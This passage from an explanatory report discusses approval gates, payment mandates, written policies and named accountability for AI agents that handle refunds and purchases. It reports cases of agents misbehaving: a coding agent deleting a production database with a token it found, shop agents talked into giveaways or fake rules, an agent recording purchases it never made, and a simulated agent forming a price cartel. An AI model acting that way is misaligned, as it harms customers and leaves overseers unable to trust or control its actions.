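|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund $640.00 to card ending 4417 | The stored request |
| Message | Full text of the email to the customer | The stored request |
| Booking | One ticket, $720.00 paid, cancelled today | Booking system |
| Rule | $80.00 cancellation fee, rest refundable | Fare rules |
| Earlier refunds | None on this booking | Payment software |
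| Risk | Hard to reverse, above the desk's limit | The gate's own rules |
| Reason | "The fare rules allow a refund minus the fee" | The agent |

The last column matters because an agent that has misread the fare rules will probably also explain them wrongly. If the duty manager sees only the agent's summary, she is checking the agent's conclusion against its own account of the facts. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

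Even a good explanation can leave something out. IMDA praises CodeBuddy for explaining complicated commands and their side effects in plain language, and gives the example of a command that backs up a database. The explanation correctly says that the command will not change the database, but it does not mention that the backup file's name contains only the date, so a second run on the same day would ordinarily overwrite the first backup.

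### Ways to answer

IMDA thinks a plain yes or no is enough for simple actions. It suggests letting people edit more complex proposals, such as an agent's plan, and requiring a written justification for high-risk ones.

| Response | What the duty manager does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Releases or stops the $640 | Quick, and easy to record | One wrong detail means another round |
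| Edit | Corrects the amount, then releases it | Saves a nearly correct proposal | Nobody has checked the correction |
| Plan approval | Approves the cancellation, refund and email together | One decision covers linked actions | Later steps may depend on earlier results |
| Written reason | Explains the decision before it takes effect | Leaves a record for later review | Takes time, and people may reuse a stock phrase |

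In LangChain's example of editing, a person changes an email's recipient before it is sent. Editing is useful, but it makes the checker a maker too. If the duty manager means to correct an amount to $640 but types $460, the mistake is hers, in a part of the transaction she was supposed to check. A second person could check any edit that changes an amount or a payee. LangChain also advises keeping edits small, because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool more than once.

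A plan might be to cancel the ticket with the airline, refund the $640 and email the customer. One approval can cover all three steps if their exact details are already set. But if the airline charges an unexpected $30 when the agent cancels the ticket, the refund may no longer be right, and the gate should stop the remaining steps and require a new approval.

A written reason for rejecting an action is useful for the record and can also help the agent correct its request. When someone rejects an action in Claude Code and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment and continues working, whereas a plain "no" in the main conversation ends its turn. For example, the comment "The fee is $80, not $60" would let the agent correct a refund and submit a new request. LangChain has a separate "respond" option for answering an agent's questions, and warns developers not to use it for refusals. The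 software treats the response as a successful result, so an agent whose refund request was refused this way might tell the customer that the refund was on its way.

### Approving a purchase in advance

Suppose the customer gets her $640 and tells her own shopping agent to spend it on another flight. The airline and the payment company did not see that conversation, so they need proof of what she authorised. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide it. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. A working group there, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing it further.

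AP2 uses mandates, which are digital records with a cryptographic signature, so that other companies can check who signed them and whether anything has changed since. A checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying, and a payment mandate covers paying for it. If she is available when the agent is ready to buy, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives roughly these steps:

1. The agent fills a basket and the airline signs the final terms.
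2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in an app, shows her those terms.
3. She confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. A hash ties them to the airline's terms.
4. The agent passes the payment mandate to her credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the mandate and only then releases a payment token.
5. The airline compares the checkout mandate with the current basket, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate before taking the money.

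This gate is much the same as the travel company's, but its parts are divided among several businesses. The hash stops the agent from swapping the flight after she has approved it, and the wallet withholds the means of payment from the agent until she signs. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, also forbids using a language model in the trusted surface, so the agent does not control the screen where she gives her approval.

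The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 added purchases in the user's absence. The customer might want her agent to buy a ticket as soon as the price falls below $640, even if she is asleep. She signs "open" mandates, which set limits for the purchase and name the agent that may use them. When the agent finds a suitable flight, the agent itself signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, and the airline and the wallet check them against her limits. AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the job. One sample mandate covers a single model of gold trainer from a single shop and expires after an hour.

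Limits like these work better for buying trainers than for booking flights. For the checkout, AP2 defines a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items, and the payment mandate can add a budget. Anyone may define another kind of limit, but they must supply an exact method for checking it. A traveller's rule of "no connections under two hours" could become a limit, but "nothing too tiring" is too vague to check that way.

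### What a mandate leaves unsettled

The original version of AP2, from 2025, gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes when the user wanted red ones. If the user approved the basket with the blue shoes in it, the signed mandate shows the mistake. If the agent bought them on its own, against the limits the user had signed, comparing the mandate with the order reveals the discrepancy. The document introduces these examples as an outline of who could be liable, but it lists only the evidence for each and leaves the allocation of liability to the payment networks' contracts. Version 0.2 leaves the details of using mandates to resolve a dispute outside the specification's scope.

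A harder problem arises if the agent obeys every limit and still buys the wrong thing. Suppose it buys a $610 flight on an airline the customer allowed, but with a connection as tight as the one in Goodwin's example. The signatures are valid and the price is under the limit, so every check passes. She would never have chosen that flight, but the mandates would prove that she authorised a purchase of this kind, which could even weaken her case.

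The mistake may also happen before she signs. The shopping agent drafts the mandates, and AP2 does not specify how the agent should turn her request into limits. If she says "next Friday" and the agent records the wrong one, she has to notice the error on the approval screen. Her signature is good evidence of what the screen showed her, but much weaker evidence that she read it.

Merchants can catch some of these mistakes. AP2 lets a merchant bring the user back to confirm when it is unsure what she wants. In an example from the 2025 version, a user wants two concert tickets near the stage for at most $1,000, and three types of seat qualify. The merchant could ask the user to choose or sell the agent the cheapest tickets that fit. The merchant decides which to do, and has to weigh the risk of a return against the risk of losing the sale.

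A mandate is also useful only to those who can see it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. In October, EMVCo, which sets the technical standards for chip cards, was still developing a way for them to get this information. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which examines AP2 and three other protocols, concludes that checking each message separately is not enough for security, because authorisation, payment and service must stay consistent across all stages.

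Luitel shows what happens without that consistency. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. The agent could pay because it still had an access token the user had approved, perhaps weeks earlier, for shopping in general. A merchant that followed AP2 would have refused the order without a checkout mandate, but an agent with such a token can still buy from merchants that don't require a mandate.

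Luitel thinks the user should approve a structured version of each task before the agent starts. For the shirt, that version might allow 15 minutes of searching but no purchase and no transfer of purchasing power to another agent. The retailer and the payment service could then check the agent's actions against those limits. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority to an agent. But according to Luitel, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's instruction to the final charge.

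## What can a written policy do, and where does it fall short?

Software can check an amount, a payee or an expiry date. But much of what a company wants from its agent is less exact, such as honest answers and fair treatment of customers. The company has to write down these expectations and rely on its employees and the agent to follow them.

### What a policy is good for

The travel company's one-page policy settles questions before a customer is waiting for the answer. The directors can decide calmly whether to ever refund a non-refundable ticket, which is harder for an employee with an upset passenger on the phone. Two passengers with the same ticket should then get the same refund, even if one argues better. IMDA describes a system that Bank of Singapore wanted for this kind of consistency, which drafts memos on the sources of clients' wealth. The agents work from the bank's internal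 guidelines, and employees approve the memos.

A written policy can help new employees learn what the company expects, and may make an agent more predictable. IMDA considers an agent more likely to make mistakes if it chooses every step itself than if it follows a set procedure. Auditors also need a written standard to check decisions against. If an agent refunds £140 and the company has no written fare rules, nobody can show that the refund was £36 too high.

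### Project Vend

An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to written procedures. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

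The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. Its worst loss came from buying a large batch of cubes and selling them for less than it paid. Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube.

One employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it broke its own policy within days by offering them again.

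Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much healthier business in the second phase. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and customers had to wait longer, but its promises became more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures and checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from its mistakes.

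This test can't isolate the effect of procedures, because Anthropic changed many things at once. Claudius moved to newer models and got a browser, software for tracking customers and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. The employees who were its customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. Still, the procedure was only an instruction in a prompt, and Claudius seems to have followed it reasonably well.

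Another change was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that no price could have a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, which should concern any company that plans to have one agent approve another's refunds.

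Besides the two phases Anthropic has reported on, the shop also ran in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in late 2025. The journalist who restocked it describes this in Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. At first a person had to approve each order, but later Claudius could make single purchases of up to $80 without approval. It kept strictly to its rules while it had only a handful of users, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced a giveaway. Another told it that it was breaking a newspaper rule he had made up, which points to the risk that an agent that defers to written rules will also defer to fake ones.

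Claudius lost more than $1,000. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) lists a PlayStation 5 and a live fish among the things Claudius gave away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 spending limit, so if the limit worked, somebody presumably approved that order.

Newer agents are better at this. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which models run a vending machine for a year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports more mixed results from a test with about 25 Fortune journalists. Andon Labs' agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

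### Cases nobody foresaw

During the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now. Seymour Cash supported the idea and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the January price in cash. A colleague then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. A rule about minimum margins didn't address this problem, and few people writing a policy for an office snack shop would have thought to include onion futures.

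Other gaps are more mundane. At a Stockholm café that Andon Labs also runs with an AI manager, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, but dropped the idea after they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

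A more capable agent does not necessarily make gaps in a written policy less important. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than its rivals in a simulated shop, but also formed a cartel to fix prices and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. It was pursuing the goal it had been given. A company that tells a capable agent to maximise profit should also write down what the agent may not do to earn it.

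A general clause, such as "obey the law and use common sense", can cover cases that specific rules miss, and the travel company should probably have one. But applying it takes judgement, and the company was already unsure of the agent's judgement. The clause would cover the onion contract, for example, only if the agent recognised that the contract was illegal, and neither Claudius nor Cash did.

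### When the agent contradicts the policy

An agent can give a customer the wrong answer even when the written policy covers the case correctly. It may have misread the policy, never seen it, or read an old version. Air Canada was held liable when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, even though its policy page was correct.

IMDA describes the last problem at Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires. The agent gave inaccurate answers when it found several versions of the same document, some of them expired. It also copied from earlier questionnaires that had relied on expired documents. To address this, the company recorded each document's version and expiry date so that software could select only the current ones, rather than telling the agent to be more careful.

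The travel company has the same weakness if it keeps its fare rules on the website, in the staff handbook and in the agent's prompt. An employee who changes the cancellation fee from £36 to £40 has to update all three. Keeping one copy that the website and the agent both read would remove that source of error, although the agent could still misread it.

Two agents can also have conflicting instructions. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent may be following its own policy, yet the customer is promised a refund and then refused it.

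### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes in detail what happened.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and decided to solve it by deleting a volume, a storage area at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an API token, a kind of digital key, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

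The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy, but the volume held the live production database that PocketOS's customers depended on. Railway's system accepted the request without asking for confirmation and deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a backup that was three months old, so all the reservations and new customers since then were missing. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's own newer customers were also missing from its database, although the payment service was still billing them.

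Cursor's own prompt and PocketOS's project rules both contained written safety rules. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible commands that the user had not requested, and wrote that it had "violated every principle". This answer is good evidence that the agent had the rules, but much weaker evidence of why it deleted the data.

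The rule the agent quoted was about commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so on a strict reading the rule arguably did not apply. Anyone who understood why the rule existed would still have stopped, and the agent treated the deletion as a violation.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and critics blame him as well. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to production code. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* criticizes PocketOS for not keeping the agent strictly in a test environment. When sungkhum raised the incident on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another user replied that people should be fine if they did not leave such a key in a random file. Information Age reports that Crane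 answered his critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

That is true, but it is only a partial defence. The agent could read the file, so in practice it had whatever access the key in that file gave. But Crane had reason to think the key was harmless, and the companies disagree about whether he could have created a safer one. Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but admits Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose.

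Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS's customers still spent a Saturday without their bookings. The backups had only looked unavailable, according to Abdelwahab, and Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters. Early reports, such as the one in The Indian Express, describe lasting gaps because they appeared before the recovery.

### From written rules to enforced ones

Crane wrote that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and Railway's changes fit that view. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website. Deletions through the API took effect at once, because automated programs had long relied on the API doing what they asked. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo those too. The delay works even if the agent has never read a safety rule, and a key that could change only web domains would also work in that case.

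IMDA prefers enforced limits to prompt instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. Similarly, if an agent must follow steps in a set order, it considers building that order into the workflow more robust than telling the agent to follow it. It also notes that different users tend to write different instructions, whereas a company can define one limit for everybody. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or review by a person.

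The travel company could treat the four rules in its policy like this:

| Written rule | Enforced version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only what the fare rules allow | Software calculates the refund from the ticket type, and the agent cannot change it | Someone entered the wrong ticket type |
| Book only after the customer confirms | The booking tool stays locked until the customer confirms the names, dates and price on a separate screen | The customer overlooks a wrong date |
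| Quote only the current price | Software inserts the price into the message | The price is right but belongs to another flight |
| Messages must agree with the published terms | No exact rule, though a second model can compare the draft with the terms | The second model misses a misleading omission |

The first three conversions are worth making, and they also reduce what an approver has to check.

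Enforced rules can also be wrong, and a wrong rule produces the same error every time it applies. If the travel company strands a passenger and owes her the fare plus a hotel bill, its refund limit will block the payment. The company needs an employee who can authorise an exception, ideally through a separate process that the agent cannot use. EDPS (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor on human oversight of automated decisions, also covers systems that run on fixed rules without any AI.

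### After something has gone wrong

PocketOS's safety rules did not help a rental company with a customer at the counter that Saturday morning. Crane had to reconstruct bookings, and Railway's employees had to find the data. The agent gave an explanation and something like an apology, but it could not compensate anyone, and its promise to do better would not bind the next agent.

A written policy also cannot replace a person's judgment about when to make an exception. If a passenger with a non-refundable ticket cancels because her mother has died, the travel company's agent may quote the fare rules correctly and still produce a result that the directors would be ashamed of. Someone with authority has to decide whether to pay. The policy can usefully specify who that is and how much they may spend.

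Anthropic reports that its Project Vend agents still needed a lot of human support, partly to get them out of awkward situations with customers. Andon Labs advertises businesses without human decision-makers and lets an agent run its shop in San Francisco. But the two people who work there are formally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so they don't depend on the agent alone.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight policies

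A company that knows these weaknesses may write another policy, requiring a person to oversee the agent. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that this can make things worse (Green, 2021). He writes that such policies assume people can provide the oversight, but the evidence suggests they often cannot. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable, because a person will supposedly catch its errors, and helps the vendor and the government agency using it avoid responsibility for the harm.

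This could happen at the travel company without bad intentions. If the agent got one refund in ten wrong in a trial, the directors might refuse to use it, or they might accept it because an employee would check every refund. The employee would then have six wrong refunds a day to find, and nobody would know how many he or she found.

European data protection law gives people certain protections when software alone makes important decisions about them. Tech Policy Press argues that a technology company can avoid these protections by setting up a human review department, without seriously considering whether it should use the technology at all. It adds that responsibility then moves to scattered reviewers who have little power to change the system.

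Green is writing about government, where an algorithm may predict something that an official cannot verify at the time. The argument applies less directly to refunds, which usually have a right answer that an employee can look up, though busy employees may not do so. The difference is smaller for messages, where the approver must judge whether a customer would be misled.

A better reply is to make the oversight policy testable. IMDA wants companies to audit their approvers regularly, for example by tracking how often they reject or change the agent's proposals and how long they take. Very few rejections or changes, or very quick decisions, may indicate rubber-stamping. They could also mean that the agent's proposals are good, so the company would have to review some of the decisions themselves. The audits would still give it some evidence of whether its approvers are effective.

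Green's own proposal is similar. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. A company can copy the first stage, but the second has no real equivalent in business, since the travel company's customers do not vote on its refund agent. The directors would judge their own evidence and would have a financial interest in finding it good enough.

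## What changes when a named person is accountable?

Good evidence about the travel company's approvers is of little use if nobody has the job of acting on it. Suppose a customer-service employee notices that the agent has just refunded three passengers £36 too much each. She can see from the written policy that the refunds are wrong, but the policy does not name anyone to call, and she cannot switch off the agent herself.

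Naming the head of customer operations as the accountable person can give the employee someone to send her warning to. It can also mean that the head has the power to stop the agent, must explain to the directors what happened, and faces some consequence if the explanation is poor. Making a named person bear the consequence without the other three changes is probably worse than naming nobody.

If the agent makes all 60 daily refunds £36 too high, delaying a warning from Tuesday until a meeting on Friday costs the company £6,480. Some financial firms have had a similar problem. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA found that they had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so employees had no clear way to raise problems when risks emerged. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability.

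The duty to explain mostly affects what people do beforehand, because someone who expects questions has a reason to keep records. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises financial firms to have evidence ready for their supervisors, including a list of their AI systems, the approvals and test results for each, and a log of fixes.

Mills argues that personal accountability can restrain a firm that would otherwise treat regulatory penalties as a cost of growing quickly. The travel company might calculate, perhaps correctly, that wrong refunds cost less than a second approver. A manager whose own job is at risk will weigh the decision differently. Personal accountability only works if the company can't absorb the consequences for the manager, which is why the FCA's rules forbid firms from paying an employee's fine.

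### The company still owes the customer

When a company names someone inside it as accountable, the customer's legal claim is normally still against the company. When Moffatt won, Air Canada owed the money, and the tribunal did not need to identify the employee who had set up the chatbot. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, similarly interprets the FCA's position as being that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, vendors or language models. A customer cannot sue the AI agent either, because AI systems have no legal personality in English law.

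Companies argue among themselves about who pays. The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings* reports that Richard Wormald of Mastercard said agents may eventually have to share the liability that now generally falls on merchants. Presumably, the companies behind the agents would bear that share.

An employee can sometimes be personally liable for their own negligence, but a customer who is owed £104 has little reason to sue them. Accountability inside the company is therefore separate from legal liability. If the travel company answered a complaint by blaming the employee who clicked "approve", it would be trying to shift responsibility to the employee, as Air Canada tried to shift it to its chatbot.

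### The Senior Managers Regime

British finance has the most fully developed system of named accountability. The Senior Managers Regime began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, after a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could avoid blame by pointing to collective decisions. It does not apply to ordinary refunds at a travel company, but it shows what named accountability needs in order to work.

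A firm must assess whether its candidate for a senior role is fit and proper, and the regulator must approve the appointment. The firm also submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person answers for. This should make it harder for two managers to claim afterwards that each thought the other was in charge.

The manager must take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches in that area. To hold the manager liable, the regulator must show both that a breach occurred there and that the manager failed to do what someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to do. Parliament originally legislated to put the burden of proof on the manager, but that provision never came into force. If the regulator succeeds, it can fine or publicly censure the manager, restrict or suspend their approval, or ban them from the industry.

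The travel company could copy most of this. Its statement might make the head of customer operations responsible for the agent's refunds, bookings, quotes and messages, including the payment limits and the number of people on the desk. The sanctions are harder to copy. The directors can withhold a bonus or remove that person from the job, but they would be judging someone they appointed, over a system they probably approved.

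AI makes it less obvious whose name belongs in the statement. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes that the regulators have declined to create a separate senior role for AI. In many firms attention will fall on the chief operations officer, who normally oversees technology, while the chief risk officer oversees risk controls. But a manager who runs insurance claims is also responsible for claims that an AI tool handles, and Addleshaw Goddard thinks this manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the IT department. By that logic, the travel company is right to name its head of customer operations rather than whoever installed the agent.

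### Carlos Abarca and TSB

The case of TSB, a British bank, shows what "reasonable steps" can mean when somebody else built the technology. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform. The data arrived safely, but problems with the platform immediately disrupted online, mobile and telephone banking, as well as branches. TSB took until December to return to normal. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and in 2022 the regulators fined it £48.65 million.

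In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. SABIS, a company in the same group as TSB's Spanish owner, supplied TSB's IT platform and relied on many subcontractors. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing whether SABIS could do the work, and had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform.

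The PRA asked what Abarca had done to find out whether the supplier's assurances were sound, and it did not need to show that he had caused the faults. A manager who buys an AI agent can expect the same question. If the vendor reports that its agent gets 99% of refunds right, the head of customer operations should ask whose refunds the vendor tested and under which fare rules.

Abarca's fine was only about one six-hundredth of TSB's, and it came five years after the failure. But he paid it himself, whereas the bank had paid the customers' compensation, and the PRA published its findings under his name.

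### Has the regime changed how people behave?

UK regulators think that holding named managers accountable improves behaviour and makes firms safer. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026), which sets out changes to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, describes the regime as "widely regarded" as having made firms and the financial system safer. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour.

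The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because the firms were answering a question from their own supervisor about a regime they had spent a lot of money adopting. All the banks also joined the regime at the same time, so there is no obvious group of similar British banks to compare them with. Conduct might have improved anyway after the fines and scandals of the previous decade. The survey suggests that managers noticed the regime and took it seriously, but it does not show that customers came to less harm.

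HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also concludes that several of the regime's statutory requirements have not brought additional improvements in governance or conduct. Its main example is certification, which covers employees below senior manager level whose work could cause significant harm. Firms must assess these employees every year and issue each a certificate. Large firms reported thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality.

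Most of the 58 responses came from an industry that would save money from the change, so some suspicion is fair. A minority argued that certification spreads a sense of personal responsibility among staff below the top. Still, certifying thousands of people plausibly does less than making a few answer for something specific. The travel company would learn little from an annual form in which all its employees confirm that they are responsible for AI.

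### The 2026 reforms

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. The PRA's first changes took effect on 24 April 2026 and deal largely with vacancies. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, someone else can fill in without approval. The firm used to have 12 weeks to obtain approval for a permanent arrangement, but now it only has to submit a complete application in that time.

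Some firms asked for up to 26 weeks of temporary cover. The PRA refused, because gaps in accountability could undermine its objectives and firms ought to plan for succession. It also decided to apply the conduct rules for senior managers to whoever is filling in. Two respondents opposed this, and others wanted the rules applied proportionately, but the PRA already considers how long someone has been in a role when it judges whether they took reasonable steps.

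That approach seems sensible for the travel company too. If the head of customer operations goes on leave for three weeks, the deputy should have the power to stop the agent as soon as the leave begins. It would be unfair to hold the deputy accountable a day later for a refund limit that the head set in March.

The Treasury's larger changes need primary legislation. They would take certification out of the statute and let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. Managers appointed this way would have the same duties as those who need approval. The changes would also remove the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide what to require.

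HM Treasury reports that some respondents feared having fewer senior roles would leave important risks with no clear owner, and some feared the remaining managers would carry a disproportionate share of the responsibility. A company could create both problems at once if it makes one "head of AI" accountable for all its AI agents and the managers of refunds, marketing and bookings decide the agents are no longer their concern.

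### When the agent does the work

According to Mills, the regime is effective when a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it or guides it. When the AI prepares an action and a person approves it, accountability remains clear but oversight becomes harder. When AI takes over more of the work and the person only observes, Mills expects firms to struggle to produce evidence of meaningful human control. Accountability then "remains clear but harder to exercise".

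Elsewhere Mills seems less confident, and warns of a possible gap between what an AI system did and the regulator's ability to identify who was actually responsible. The two statements are consistent if being named as accountable is different from having control over the system. The travel company can always look up who is accountable for refunds. But if that person has only a log of 60 payments and a monthly total, it is much less clear what they could have done about the fortieth payment.

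Mills also thinks a firm must do more than state that a person remains "in the loop". It has to decide what this person is supposed to do, what information they get, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how they pass a problem upwards. The travel company has to answer these questions for the desk employee as much as for the senior manager, and its answers for the two should be quite different.

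Accountability is harder to judge when a tool fails in ways its owners expected. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a senior manager who introduces an AI tool after a successful pilot, knowing that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and taking imperfect precautions. Customers then get an answer in two days instead of a month, and in 95% of cases the answer is the same as before. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The lawyers see strong arguments that this manager is not "personally culpable", but consider the matter arguable under the current rules.

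A lot probably depends on what the manager does after launch. At the travel company, a 5% failure rate would mean three bad refunds a day, or about 90 a month. Approving the agent might have been reasonable given the evidence from the pilot, but leaving it unchanged after the first 90 complaints would be a new decision, made with better information and much harder to defend.

### Guidance on AI

The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), a summary of responses to a discussion paper on AI, reports the financial industry's view that existing governance and the regime for senior managers were sufficient to address AI risks. In 2026 no firm asked Mills to change the accountability model, but by then many wanted to know what it required of them. According to Ropes & Gray, some firms had held back from using third-party tools that make automated decisions because they were unsure who would be accountable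 for them.

Managers' refusal to answer for an AI tool could be a drawback of the regime or a sign that it works. If no manager will answer for a tool, it may well be too early for the bank to use it. But if managers refuse because they can't tell what the regulator expects, the bank is avoiding legal uncertainty, and customers may lose a useful service for no good reason.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for comprehensive guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

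According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their part of the business from the design stage. They need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what others tell them. A firm should be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. The FCA also warns firms not to rely too heavily on a person stepping in to prevent bad outcomes. If someone keeps having to correct the AI, the firm should consider changing the AI or how it is used.

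The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near misses. For the travel company, a near miss would be a wrong refund that the desk stopped. Such a case is easy to forget because nobody lost money. The head of customer operations still needs to hear about it, since the agent may propose the same refund on a busier day, when the desk might miss it.

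Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in the opinion piece *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the guidance leaves the regulator's expectations largely unclear. The complaint has some merit. A manager now knows to understand the system, monitor it and challenge it, but still doesn't know whether a failure rate of 5% is acceptable. A regulator could hardly set one acceptable rate for mortgages, insurance claims and chatbots, so managers may have to wait for enforcement cases to find out where the limits are.

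### The European Union's duty to assign oversight

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, remain alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

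These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the date is now 2 December 2027.

The list covers areas such as recruitment, education, policing and access to essential services. In finance, it includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. Ordinary refunds and hotel bookings are not on it, so most of what the travel company's agent does falls outside Article 26. The company would have to check the Act again if it added a feature that decided which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, or one that inferred callers' anger from their voices.

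Article 26 has no equivalent of the senior manager. The company assigns the overseers and is fined if it breaks the rule. This protects the overseer better than the British regime would if a firm gave an approver responsibility without support, but it doesn't specify which executive has to explain why the overseers had no training. A company covered by neither law could reasonably adopt both Britain's named executive and the EU's requirement that overseers have competence, authority and support.

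### The moral crumple zone

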